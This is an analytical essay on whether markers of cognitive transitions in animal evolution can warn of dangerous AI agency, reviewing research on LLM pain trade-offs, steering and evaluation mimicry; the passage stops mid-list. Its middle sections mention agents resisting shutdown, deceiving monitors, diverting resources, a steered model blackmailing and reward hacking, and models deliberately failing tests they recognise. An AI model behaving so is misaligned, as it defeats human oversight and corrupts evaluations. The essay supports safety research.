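# Evolutionary markers of cognitive transitions as early warning indicators for AI agency

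## Agency, evolutionary transitions and early warning: the terms of the question

Agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Animals had simple forms of it long before any animal was generally intelligent. Biologists and philosophers have tried to work out the steps by which it evolved, including which kinds of learning came first, when animals began to plan, and how their nervous systems changed. For some of these steps, they have proposed transition markers, which are observable traits whose presence is evidence that a lineage has completed the step. The question is whether the same markers would be useful for artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems might also pursue goals before they are generally intelligent, in which case signs of goal pursuit could warn of trouble while the systems are still fairly limited.

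Systems with little or no intelligence can do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of an April 2026 article by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate its mammalian hosts despite having almost no intelligence. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and within a day a tenth of the early internet had stopped working. No alert went out, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi*, because nobody had considered such an event plausible.

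There are two reasons, though, to doubt that these markers can give early warning of AI agency. Researchers designed most of them to detect consciousness or to sort animals by type of mind, so they may not detect danger. AI systems also need not develop abilities in the order that animals did. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, puts the origin of one simple kind of learning at perhaps 600 million years ago. Language arrived at the very end of that period, whereas today's AI systems started with it.

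Most of them rest on a language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. On its own, a language model only answers prompts. Reinforcement learning is a further kind of training in which the system tries things, its results are scored, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it take a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or spending money. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, updated in July 2026, describes an agent whose user asks for a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, the agent looks up showtimes and reviews, takes into account what the user has liked before, and buys the ticket.

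### What agency is, and what it is not

Chai and Railton doubt that a single canonical definition of agency is worth looking for. They describe a profile made up of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and putting energy or thought into reaching them.
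3. Expectation: assigning an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the strength of those values, or by some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: working out and carrying through sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when outcomes differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: doing all of this more or less without outside control.

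Two of Chai and Railton's simplest examples are a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner. The larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a reef to anchor itself. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by wandering around it, starts up now and then to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either an agent. Both differ from a grain of sand that a current carries along the same path, because explaining their paths well requires an account of what they are trying to achieve.

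The vacuum cleaner is ahead of the larva on learning, but the larva is arguably ahead on autonomy, since nobody built it for a purpose or can switch it off. A single scale of agency would have to trade these against each other, which is the reason for using a profile. For the same reason, the question "does this system have agency?" is usually too coarse to base a warning on. A system is goal-directed to the degree that the pursuit of a particular outcome explains what it does. The goal need not originate in the system. Humans still set most of the end goals of AI agents, and the agents fill in the sub-goals and plans.

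Chai and Railton use "intelligence" to mean flexible problem-solving across many tasks and environments. They think it evolved together with agency, since acting and seeing what happens is one of the main ways to learn. But a particular system can have one without the other. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at a hard task and takes no action in the world. AlphaZero taught itself by self-play and pursued victory at board games such as chess and Go, but could do nothing outside such games. General competence, meaning skill across most kinds of intellectual work at about the level of trained people, requires far more than either system can do. Skill can also exist without understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that nature is full of "competence without comprehension", and in *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) he recommends assuming that an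 animal lacks human-level understanding until evidence shows otherwise.

Consciousness is a separate matter. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience such as pains, colours and sounds. Chai and Railton see the beginnings of access consciousness in AI systems that model themselves, but little reason at present to attribute phenomenal consciousness to AI agents. Agency does not seem to require felt experience. A corporation pursues goals, follows or breaks rules and outlives its members, yet no one supposes that the corporation itself has a unified psyche. Some of the literature on markers nevertheless treats agency as part of the evidence for consciousness. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka,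 2020) lists eight hallmarks, including "agency and embodiment", that would together suffice for a living thing to be conscious.

### Three basic kinds of learning

Many of the proposed steps are steps in learning. The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which an organism stops responding to a repeated stimulus that doesn't matter. *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, contracts when something touches it, but contracts less and less if the touches continue and do no harm.

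Classical conditioning is learning that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs regularly heard a bell before food arrived. Food already made them salivate, and after enough pairings the bell did too. The food came regardless of what the dogs did. In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, the animal learns from the consequences of its own behaviour. If a hungry rat presses a lever by chance and gets food, it will press the lever more often. Edward Thorndike called this tendency to repeat what succeeds and drop what fails the law of effect. Reinforcement learning in AI also makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the reward usually changes the network during training, and most networks then stay fixed in use.

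Godfrey-Smith used a 2013 survey of invertebrate learning to compare which animals are capable of classical and operant conditioning. Classical conditioning is found almost everywhere among animals with a left and a right side, including a nematode worm with 302 neurons, and one study reports it in a sea anemone. Operant conditioning has been found in bees, crabs and crickets but, so far, in no worm. These results suggest that every operant learner is also a classical learner but not the reverse, as we would expect if classical conditioning had to evolve first. The pattern may be unreliable, however, because experimenters may have used the wrong stimuli or never published their failures. The biologist Björn Brembs has also argued that most experiments fit either description, since a rat that presses a lever for food, for example, may have learned only that the feeling of pressing it predicts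 food. Even in a well-studied animal, then, the same behaviour can be consistent with two different mechanisms.

### Major transitions

The idea of major evolutionary transitions comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who proposed a list of eight in 1995. *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) gives them as the moves from replicating molecules to protocells, from separate genes to chromosomes, from RNA to DNA, from simple cells to cells with a nucleus, from asexual clones to sexual populations, from single cells to multicellular organisms, from solitary animals to colonies, and from primate societies to human societies with language. A transition qualified if things that once reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, or if the storage or transmission of information changed. The origin of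 DNA meets only the information criterion, and critics have complained that the list is therefore a miscellany.

Cognitive versions of the major transitions framework borrow its idea that some changes alter what can evolve afterwards. Chromosomes, for example, may have spread because linking genes together reduced conflict among them, and only later did they make large gene networks possible. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, apply this reasoning to brains. They argue that if a new ability was useful at once, ordinary natural selection explains it and calling it a major transition adds nothing. If it helped only distant descendants, its origin is unexplained, because selection cannot act on future benefits. They therefore look for changes in the wiring of nervous systems that saved energy at the time and opened up new abilities later.

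On their view, a lineage may cross a major transition and gain no new ability for a while. A change in structure could therefore come well before the behaviour it makes possible and give early warning of it, but a purely behavioural test would miss that change.

Researchers disagree about whether cognitive transitions belong on the original list. Saberi treats them as a distinct category because the evolution of associative learning did not produce a new kind of reproducing individual. On Saberi's reading, the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka count their own transitions in learning as part of the wider list, or at least as overlapping with it. The lists are also still growing. In *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) adds a "transition zero", in which unspecialised cells coordinated a body's behaviour before neurons evolved.

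### Four ladders

Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test" is the best known of the proposals. Its premise is that all adaptation consists of producing variants and keeping the ones that work, and it classifies creatures by where the testing happens. In a Darwinian creature, natural selection tests the whole animal. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tests its behaviours one at a time in the world, at its own risk. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first tests them in an internal model and discards the bad ones before acting. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, borrows tools and words that others have already tested. Godfrey-Smith reads the scheme as having two purposes, to mark real historical stages and to explain how design and meaning could arise in a purely physical world.

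Dennett called the four creatures "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds" and expected to find intermediates. One is the rat that gets sick after a meal just once and avoids that taste from then on. Dennett thought this learning was a crude substitute for a fast-updating internal model, even though it looks like the work of one. He thought so because the rat relies mindlessly on smell and is easy to fool.

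The other three ladders serve different purposes. Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, classify types of cognition by what an animal can learn, and they hold that the third of their five steps constitutes sentience. Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, follows the line of descent that led to humans and describes agents as feedback control systems that have a goal, decide how to pursue it in the current situation and monitor whether the action is working. His is the only one of the four ladders about agency itself. Barron and colleagues aim to explain how new kinds of cognition became possible, regardless of which species evolved them.

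| Ladder | Step | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Darwinian creatures | Adaptation by natural selection only |
| | Skinnerian creatures | Trial-and-error learning within a lifetime |
| | Popperian creatures | Testing of options in an internal model before acting |
| | Gregorian creatures | Use of tools and language that others developed |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Learning in the first neural animals | Faster, more flexible habituation and sensitisation (heightened response) |
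| | Limited associative learning | Links between simple stimuli and responses |
| | Unlimited associative learning | Open-ended links among new, compound stimuli, actions and values |
| | Imagination | Planning and learning by selecting among imagined events |
| | Symbols | Human symbolic thought and cultural learning |
| Tomasello | Goal-directed agency (early vertebrates) | Pursuit of goals, beyond mere reaction |
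| | Intentional agency (early mammals) | Choice among ways of reaching a goal |
| | Rational agency (early apes) | Causal and logical inference; a sense of one's own uncertainty |
| | Shared agency (early humans) | Joint goals, with partners regulating one another |
| Barron and colleagues | Decentralised (hydra) | A nerve net that coordinates the body locally |
| | Centralised (flatworm) | A brain that combines the senses and directs the body |
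| | Recurrent (insects) | Loops that feed output back into earlier processing |
| | Laminated (birds, mammals) | Several looping systems that work in parallel and interact |
| | Reflective (humans) | Ability to represent and change the brain's own flow of control |

The steps on these ladders do not correspond. Dennett has no step for classical conditioning, but Godfrey-Smith adds one for "Humean creatures", named after David Hume. A honeybee probably reaches the third step of Ginsburg and Jablonka's ladder and the third of Barron and colleagues', but it has no place on Tomasello's, which starts with vertebrates. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* takes Tomasello's simplest agents to be reptiles and objects that many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. Saberi thinks the lists of Ginsburg and Jablonka and of Barron and colleagues more or less match,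 but Barron and colleagues say theirs does not map easily onto the others because it lists structures, not abilities. Whether a system "has crossed the threshold" therefore depends on which list is used.

None of the four measures danger, either. The rabies virus kills people, although it adapts by natural selection alone, which would put it on the bottom rung of Dennett's tower. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) applies the evolutionary sequence to AI, but as a source of ideas for building more human-like systems.

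### Dangerous agency and what a warning needs

A system has dangerous agency if it pursues goals its operators did not authorise and is able to cause serious harm. A robot vacuum cleaner that strayed into the neighbour's flat would not qualify, because it lacks that ability. The definition also excludes much of the harm from AI, including most deliberate misuse, which Chai and Railton suspect may be the greater threat for now.

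The cases it does cover need not begin with a sinister goal. Chai and Railton describe agents that form plans to protect themselves from being switched off, that deceive the people monitoring them, or that quietly divert resources to themselves. An agent could do any of these in service of an ordinary task, so it could adopt an unauthorised sub-goal even if its operator chose the end goal carefully.

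A marker can serve as an early warning indicator only if systems that show it are more likely to become dangerous than systems that don't. Its place in an evolutionary sequence does not establish that.

An early warning sign also needs lead time, an interval before the danger long enough for people to notice and act. Transition markers are at a disadvantage here because, as Birch and colleagues describe them, they give a "no later than" date, showing that a transition is complete, not that one is coming. Any lead time must therefore come from a gap between the completed transition and the harm. In animals such gaps lasted hundreds of millions of years, but there is no guarantee of one in AI. If everyday AI systems already show a sign, it may have no lead time left.

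Finally, it must raise few false alarms, meaning positive results in systems that never become dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI system in a hundred will become dangerous, and that a marker appears in every dangerous system and in a fifth of the harmless ones. Testing a hundred systems would then produce about 21 alarms, of which one would be real. A developer who halted work at every alarm would do so needlessly about 20 times, and would probably start ignoring the alarms before the real one occurred.

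## What a marker shows about hidden machinery, in animals and in AI

Whether a system pursues goals, plans ahead or feels anything depends on what happens inside it, but a behavioural test measures only what it does. Researchers use transition markers to try to infer the internal machinery from a trait they can observe. This reasoning comes from research on the origin of life, and it works fairly well for animals. It works much less well for language models, because they can often produce the same trait in another way.

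### From heredity to life, and from learning to consciousness

Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities that would together be enough to make something alive. The theoretical biologist Tibor Gánti called these the hallmarks of life. Birch and colleagues list them as a boundary, metabolism, stability, stored information, regulation of internal conditions, growth, reproduction and death.

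Gánti, and later Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, proposed unlimited heredity as a single trait that requires all of these capacities. Unlimited heredity is the ability to found lineages that can continue indefinitely and vary in open-ended ways. DNA provides it because, although there are limits on what DNA can build, lineages could never work through all the possible forms, even in the age of the universe. A long self-copying RNA molecule adrift in a chemical soup would not last long enough to sustain such a lineage by itself. Someone who found unlimited heredity on another planet could therefore conclude that life had arisen without first settling what life is.

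Put generally, the inference goes like this:

1. List capacities that are jointly sufficient for the state of interest, meaning that anything with all of them has the state.
2. Find one observable trait that requires all of those capacities.
3. Where the trait occurs, conclude that the capacities are there too, and with them the state.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. If the trait can occur without some of the capacities, it is much weaker evidence for the state, even if the list of capacities is good.

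Ginsburg and Jablonka applied the same reasoning to consciousness. Their marker is unlimited associative learning (UAL), the open-ended learning on the third step of their ladder. Birch and colleagues argue that an animal could not learn this way without some basic form of each of the eight hallmarks of consciousness.

| Hallmark | Why UAL plausibly needs it |
|---|---|
| Global accessibility | Information from several senses has to come together |
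| Binding | Colour, sound and smell have to form one compound stimulus |
| Selective attention | The stimulus has to stand out from its background |
| Representation of world and body | Something has to stand for the stimulus when the animal stores a link |
| Integration over time | Chains of associations stretch over more than one moment |
| Evaluation | Learning from reward requires rating outcomes as good or bad |
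| Agency and embodiment | The animal has to select actions and have a body to perform them |
| Self/other distinction | The animal has to tell the effects of its own movements from outside events |

They claim only that the list is sufficient for consciousness in living organisms, given the laws of nature as they are. The more items the list includes, the more plausible it is that nothing further is needed. Even a panpsychist, who holds that all matter is conscious, could accept that these eight are enough, but theorists who think that consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mental states would not.

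Researchers can test step 2 only in humans, who can report whether they experienced something. If experimenters keep a stimulus out of a person's awareness, the person should be incapable of unlimited learning about it, even if simpler conditioning still works. Evidence of unlimited learning without awareness would count heavily against the marker.

### What the marker leaves open

A marker gives a latest possible date for a transition. The ability to describe one's own experiences could serve as a marker of consciousness, but it would show only that consciousness evolved no later than modern humans did, which nobody doubts. UAL is more useful because so many animals probably have it, which puts the date no later than the Cambrian period, roughly half a billion years ago. Consciousness could still be much older. Similarly, when an AI system passes a test, the machinery may already have been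 present in several earlier versions that nobody tested.

UAL is also only a positive marker. If the argument is sound, an animal with UAL is conscious, but an animal without it may be conscious too. Some readers wish the proposal identified organisms that are not conscious. Birch and colleagues answer that every major transition leaves grey areas, and that the clear cases on either side are enough to work with, such as a bacterium, which is alive, and a sugar molecule, which is not. That seems reasonable for a biologist dating a transition, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to release an AI system, who would like the absence of a marker to mean that the system is safe.

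An animal with only some of the eight hallmarks might have a limited kind of sentience. UAL would then mark the arrival of a fuller and more durable kind, and the date it evolved would be later than the first appearance of feeling. Birch and colleagues can accept this, since the absence of a positive marker doesn't rule out sentience. A marker of fully developed agency would have the same weakness as a warning, since a system with only half of the relevant capacities might already be able to do harm.

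Birch and colleagues avoid saying which mechanism produces consciousness, so that researchers with rival theories can all use their marker. Halina, Harrison and Klein (2022) object to this method in *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness*. They argue that the marker is plausible only if it is tied to a particular mechanism. Otherwise, they say, it doesn't settle important borderline cases and can't distinguish properties that belong together from properties that merely happen to be sufficient.

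Birch and colleagues predict that the elements of UAL will develop together in young animals, tend to occur in the same species, and be impaired together when the brain is injured. If those predictions hold, the elements probably share machinery, even if we don't yet know what it is. But the predictions are about organisms, so for an AI system, someone would have to say which mechanism matters and then look for it.

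### Original and derived versions of a trait

Viruses have unlimited heredity but are not alive on this account, so they look like a counterexample to Gánti's marker. Birch and colleagues reply that a virus can copy itself only with the help of a living host, so a world containing only viruses is impossible. They make a similar point about a computer virus, whose code is a string of digits that could vary without limit, but only after a living designer had written it. They therefore distinguish original ways of achieving a trait from derived ways, which could not exist unless the original had existed at some point.

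Birch and colleagues treat AI as another derived case. Suppose engineers build a machine that has unlimited associative learning (UAL) but few or none of the eight hallmarks of consciousness. They hold that this machine would not refute UAL as a marker, because it would owe its learning to the conscious organisms that designed it. They claim that UAL could not exist in a world where no experiencing subject had ever evolved, and the machine is compatible with that claim.

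This reply keeps the marker valid, but we can then infer little about the machine from it. Unlimited heredity in a computer virus is excellent evidence that life exists somewhere, but not that the virus itself is alive. By the same reasoning, UAL in an AI system would be evidence that conscious beings had existed, which we already know. To find out whether the system itself had the eight hallmarks, we would have to check for each one.

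The connections among the elements of UAL may also not hold in AI. Birch and colleagues say that the elements don't logically imply one another, and depend on one another only in realistic ecological settings. For instance, an animal has to hold one pattern in memory while it examines another, and it has to revise the value of a feeding site when a predator moves in nearby. An engineer can train a system to do one without the other.

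Derived versions can still be dangerous. The Morris worm was not alive, but it did a great deal of damage. In an animal, one marker stands for a whole package of abilities, so we can infer a good deal about what else the animal can do from a single result. We lose that ability to predict with a derived version, because the same result may show only that the machine can do that one thing.

### The gaming problem

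Language models can also pass a behavioural test through mimicry, which means reproducing patterns in human data without having the machinery the test was meant to detect. They can draw on human text, which contains many descriptions of how beings with goals and feelings behave. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call such mimicry the gaming problem in an essay that YFile (2023) reprinted.

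Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off and compared it to death. If a person said this, it would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training data contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so we would expect it to produce believable ones whether or not it felt anything.

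A system can game a test without intending to deceive and without using words. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that responds to pressure with a pained expression modelled on a human one, which helps trainee doctors learn how hard to press. The robot's grimace is no evidence that it feels pain, though a grimace is good evidence of pain in a person. A system might also come to game a test because doing so serves some other objective. For example, a system that learns to maximise user satisfaction may learn to seem sentient if users are more satisfied when they think it is.

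Andrews and Birch point out that the problem does not arise with crabs and octopuses, because these animals have no human data to draw on. When an octopus shows a long and varied list of markers, the best explanation is that it has the machinery that normally produces them.

Mimicry can still do harm. A model that imitates a desperate character while it has access to a company's email can send real threats. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) discusses a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model used blackmail and reward hacking more often. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the designers didn't intend. They found no significant patterns reserved for the model's own emotions, because the model used the same ones for itself, its users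 and characters in stories. So an internal pattern can drive dangerous behaviour even if it is only the model's general concept of desperation.

### How much a pass is worth

A numerical example shows how mimicry weakens a test. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 systems have the machinery that a test looks for, and that 90 of those 100 pass. How strongly a pass suggests that a system has the machinery depends on how many of the other 900 also pass.

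| Pass rate without the machinery | Passes with it | Passes without it | Chance of machinery after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 1% |
| 80% | 90 | 720 | 11% | 5% |

The first row could describe a good animal experiment. In the second row, mimicry is common, so a pass raises the probability that a system has the machinery only from 10% to 11%. In both rows, 90% of systems with the machinery pass, but the likelihood ratio, the pass rate with the machinery divided by the pass rate without it, drops from 18 to a little over 1.

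A positive-only marker can be analyzed the same way. If 20% of systems with the machinery show the marker and 1% of those without it do, a pass raises the probability from 10% to 69%, slightly more than in the first row, while a fail lowers it only to 8%.

Adding tests helps if their errors are independent. Passing two independent tests like the one in the first row would raise the probability from 10% to 97%. Two text-based tests are not independent if a model can pass both by drawing on the same human writing, so the second may add almost nothing.

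Nobody knows the true pass rates for language models. Much of the experimental work on them can be read as an attempt to find out whether models that lack the machinery would pass closer to 5% or 80% of the time.

### Hermit crabs, shocks and points

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one without another to move into. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews experiments that gave them electric shocks inside their shells. In one, the voltage rose with each shock until the crab got out. Crabs in a less preferred type of shell left at 15.0 volts on average, and those in a preferred type left at 17.7. In another, the experimenters added odours to the water. When the water smelled of a predator, 41% of the crabs left their shells, compared with 80% when it smelled of some other animal and 95% when it had no added odour.

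These experiments tested whether a reflex could explain the crabs' behavior without pain. A reflex makes an animal withdraw from a harmful stimulus without any central decision, and it would not depend on the quality of the shell or the smell of the water. The crabs were weighing the shock against what they stood to lose. Elwood regards such trade-offs as consistent with pain but not proof of it.

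In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea for language models. Scientific American named the hermit crab work as its basis. A language model has no shell to give up and no body to shock, so the experimenters used only text. They told the model to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number earning that many points. In the pain version, they said that choosing 3 would also bring momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10 or labelled from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In the pleasure version, they said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They tried each prompt 50 times on each of nine models. In a control game that didn't mention pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time.

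Four of the nine models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) made a trade-off in at least one version, meaning that most of their answers switched once the pain or pleasure passed some threshold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra point on the numerical pain scale cut the odds of choosing 3 by about 94%. Only Command R+ made trade-offs for both pain and pleasure, with both numbers and labels, but it went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it misread the order of the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity and mostly ignored pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness explains much of this blanket avoidance.

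The models that switched produced results much like the crabs', but they could have been mimicking people, and a test that rules out reflexes doesn't exclude that. The prompt gave the strength of the pain, and human writing contains plenty of information about how much pain people will put up with and for what. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge this. The models may represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated themselves, and use that knowledge when a task calls for imitation. Or the representations may motivate the models too. The choices alone don't show which is right, and even if the representations do motivate the models, we wouldn't know whether the models feel anything.

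### What later experiments found

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, worried that the words "pain" and "pleasure" were producing the trade-offs seen in earlier experiments. They kept the game but substituted things that might matter to an AI system: less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion, more human oversight and, as the one reward, free time. They tested eight models with six stimuli, making 48 combinations. They found no detectable trade-off in 26 of them and the coherent pattern they were looking for in only five. This suggests that the earlier trade-offs depended heavily on familiar vocabulary. Another possible explanation is that the models had no preferences about the substitutes.

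In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) examined the internal activity of one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, as it played the original game. They used probes, small classifiers that read specific information from that activity. The probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the earliest layers. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because they fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, and a classifier that only counted words could also partly separate them.

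They also tested whether the information influenced the choice. The model normally scored "2" above "3" by 1.25 units. Pushing its internal activity hard toward "pleasure" raised that margin by 0.94, and pushing it equally hard toward "pain" lowered it by 1.56. Small pushes had almost no effect. Pushing along the direction that feeds directly into the two answers raised the margin by about 50 units or lowered it by about 59, so the method could produce large effects. Removing the pain–pleasure component at the same place lowered the margin only to 1.125. The information was therefore present at that point in the network, but the model's choice barely depended on it.

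Another approach is to test whether a model's preferences carry over to its other behavior. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung found that models doing a letter-reading task sometimes passed up the option that would have made them more productive. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models had stable preferences, avoiding tedium and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Many of these preferences were not explained by the models' training objectives, and they were stronger in more capable models.

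Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that a preference may have no effect on how well a model works. They had seven models rank outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in various countries, and the rankings were coherent enough to predict 94% of further choices. They then set writing and translation tasks as a competition in which the winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and the work did not reliably improve in any of the 28 pairings of model and task. Urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of those pairings. An animal will work harder for what it prefers, so a preference test in animals provides some evidence about motivation, but in these models it revealed little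 beyond their choices between pairs of outcomes.

The experiment closest to shocking the crab is in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026). Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. Berg and Kaiser recorded a model's internal activity as it read passages about contentment, relief, distress, dread and similar states, and calculated the average difference in activity between the pleasant and unpleasant ones. Adding that difference to the model's activity while it runs, a technique called steering, pushes the model toward the pleasant or unpleasant side. Each model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names such as K7 and M2, writing a few sentences on each visit. In the stricter version, the model wrote everything without steering. Berg and Kaiser applied the steering only while the model reprocessed its text about one zone, and switched it off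 before asking the model which zone to continue in.

The visible words were identical in every condition, and only the cache differed. The cache is the stored results of earlier processing that a model uses as it continues. Positive steering still made models more likely to choose the zone and negative steering made them less likely, in proportion to the strength of the steering. The effect was robust in five of seven models. The design resembles conditioned place preference, a pain marker in which an animal comes to avoid the place where it was hurt.

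Emotional language in the conversation cannot explain this result, because the language was the same whichever way the model was steered. But the model may not have been acting on a state of its own. The effect was about as large when the text described someone else's visit, and the model's predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone shifted just as much. The steering seems to have marked the zone as good or bad for anyone. In one family of models, Berg and Kaiser also compared saved versions from different stages of training. The effect was almost absent in the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and emerged mainly in a later stage that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some of the machinery that connects hidden valence to choice therefore seems to come from training on preferences, and not from human text alone.

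Williams concludes that studies of this general kind, including one by Sofroniew and colleagues, have found internal states that influence behaviour, but have not separated valence from preferences, value judgements or role-play. This limitation may matter less for a warning indicator than for questions of welfare, because a developer mostly needs to know what a state will make the system do.

### When the model recognises the test

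A model that can tell a test from ordinary work may behave differently in the two, and its test results would then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus often declined to play when the pleasure was intense, and some of its refusals show that it had identified the kind of prompt it was given. In one, it wrote that it would not endorse addictive behaviour "even in a hypothetical game scenario". This shows that it recognised a made-up game, but not that it knew it was the subject of an experiment.

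Models trained since Keeling and colleagues published their prompts in full may have read the test, along with discussions of what a pass would mean. The two follow-up studies of the same game reused those prompts almost word for word. Andrews and Birch expected their own essay to end up in training data too. A shore crab can learn that a particular shelter brings shocks, but it cannot learn that the shocks are part of a study of pain.

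Systems that recognise a test could do more harm to it than mimicry does. Suppose that 80% of systems that lack the machinery pass, as in the illustration above, but half of the systems that have it and would have passed recognise the test and fail on purpose. Only 45 systems with the machinery then pass, alongside 720 without it. A pass now lowers the probability that a system has the machinery from 10% to 6%, so anyone who still treated a pass as a warning would be focusing on the systems less likely to have it.

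### Making a pass harder to fake

One remedy is to use tasks for which human writing is little help, such as those with the meaningless zone names or a maze experiment by Han and colleagues that Williams describes. They assigned rewards and penalties to emojis and trained a small language model on the maze by reinforcement learning, so the model had to learn from experience which tiles were good. Unfamiliar materials don't solve the whole problem, because a model can still apply general knowledge of how people treat rewards and penalties. It also helps to give the same test to systems that probably lack the machinery, as Berg and Kaiser did with the base model. If those systems pass just as often, passing isn't evidence of the machinery.

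A second remedy is to look inside the system. Andrews and Birch want markers based on deep features, such as the type of computation a system performs, which it could not imitate from text. The Gemma experiment shows that a probe alone is not enough, because it can detect information in a network without showing that the network uses it. Researchers also have to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes too. Even then, they need a theory of which internal features matter. Andrews and Birch think current theories of consciousness are not ready for this because those theories rest on evidence from humans. They propose comparing vertebrates, octopuses and arthropods, in which sentience may have evolved separately. Features found in all three are more likely to be essential to sentience.

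*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) offers checks that researchers can use before such a theory exists. Before attributing an internal state to a model, they should ask whether several measures of the state agree and whether it predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If they fine-tuned the model to shift the state, they should also ask whether the tuned model still differs from the original when both receive the same conversation history. The rankings that Zhou and Ackerman measured fail the second check, at least for quality of work, which they did not predict.

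The third remedy is to study systems that never learned from human text. If AlphaZero, which learned through self-play, passed a test of planning, human descriptions of planning could not explain the result. An emulation of an animal's brain would be another example. In 2014 researchers tried to emulate the nervous system of a nematode worm and put the emulation in control of a Lego robot. If an emulation of a larger brain showed the same pain markers as the animal, Andrews and Birch would take seriously the possibility that it felt pain. Leaving out human text does not rule out every shortcut, since a designer can still program the behaviour in directly, as with the robotic patient's grimace. Today's AI agents also mostly run on language models, so results from other systems apply to them only indirectly. Those results could help researchers identify the mechanisms that let a system pass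 a test without learning from human text, and researchers could then look for the same mechanisms in language models.

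## Associative learning without fixed limits

The sea slug *Aplysia californica* can strengthen or weaken links between stimuli that already trigger its reflexes, but it seems unable to form other associations. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, class this as limited associative learning. They also class the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* as a limited learner because, when two features occur together, it links each one to the reward separately, and no experiment has shown it learning about the combination.

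Unlimited associative learning (UAL), which Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed as a marker of consciousness, has limits, but no animal could reach them in its lifetime. Suppose an animal can tell apart ten colours, ten shapes, ten smells and ten sounds. If it learns only about single features, it has 40 things to learn about. If it can learn about combinations with one feature of each kind, it has 10,000, and if any combination can come to predict any other, there are about 100 million possible links.

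### Five features and their tests

Birch and colleagues define UAL by five features, and each has its own kind of experiment.

1. Compound stimuli. The animal learns about a pattern as a whole. An experimenter can punish it after stimulus A alone and after stimulus B alone, but reward it after A and B together. An animal that just added up the values of the parts would expect the pair to be worse than either one. To learn to approach the pair, it has to treat the pair as something different from its parts.
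2. Novel stimuli. Before training, the stimulus triggers no reflex and has no history of reward. The experimenter first checks that the animal does not react to, say, blue flowers with yellow spots, and then tries to teach it that they matter.
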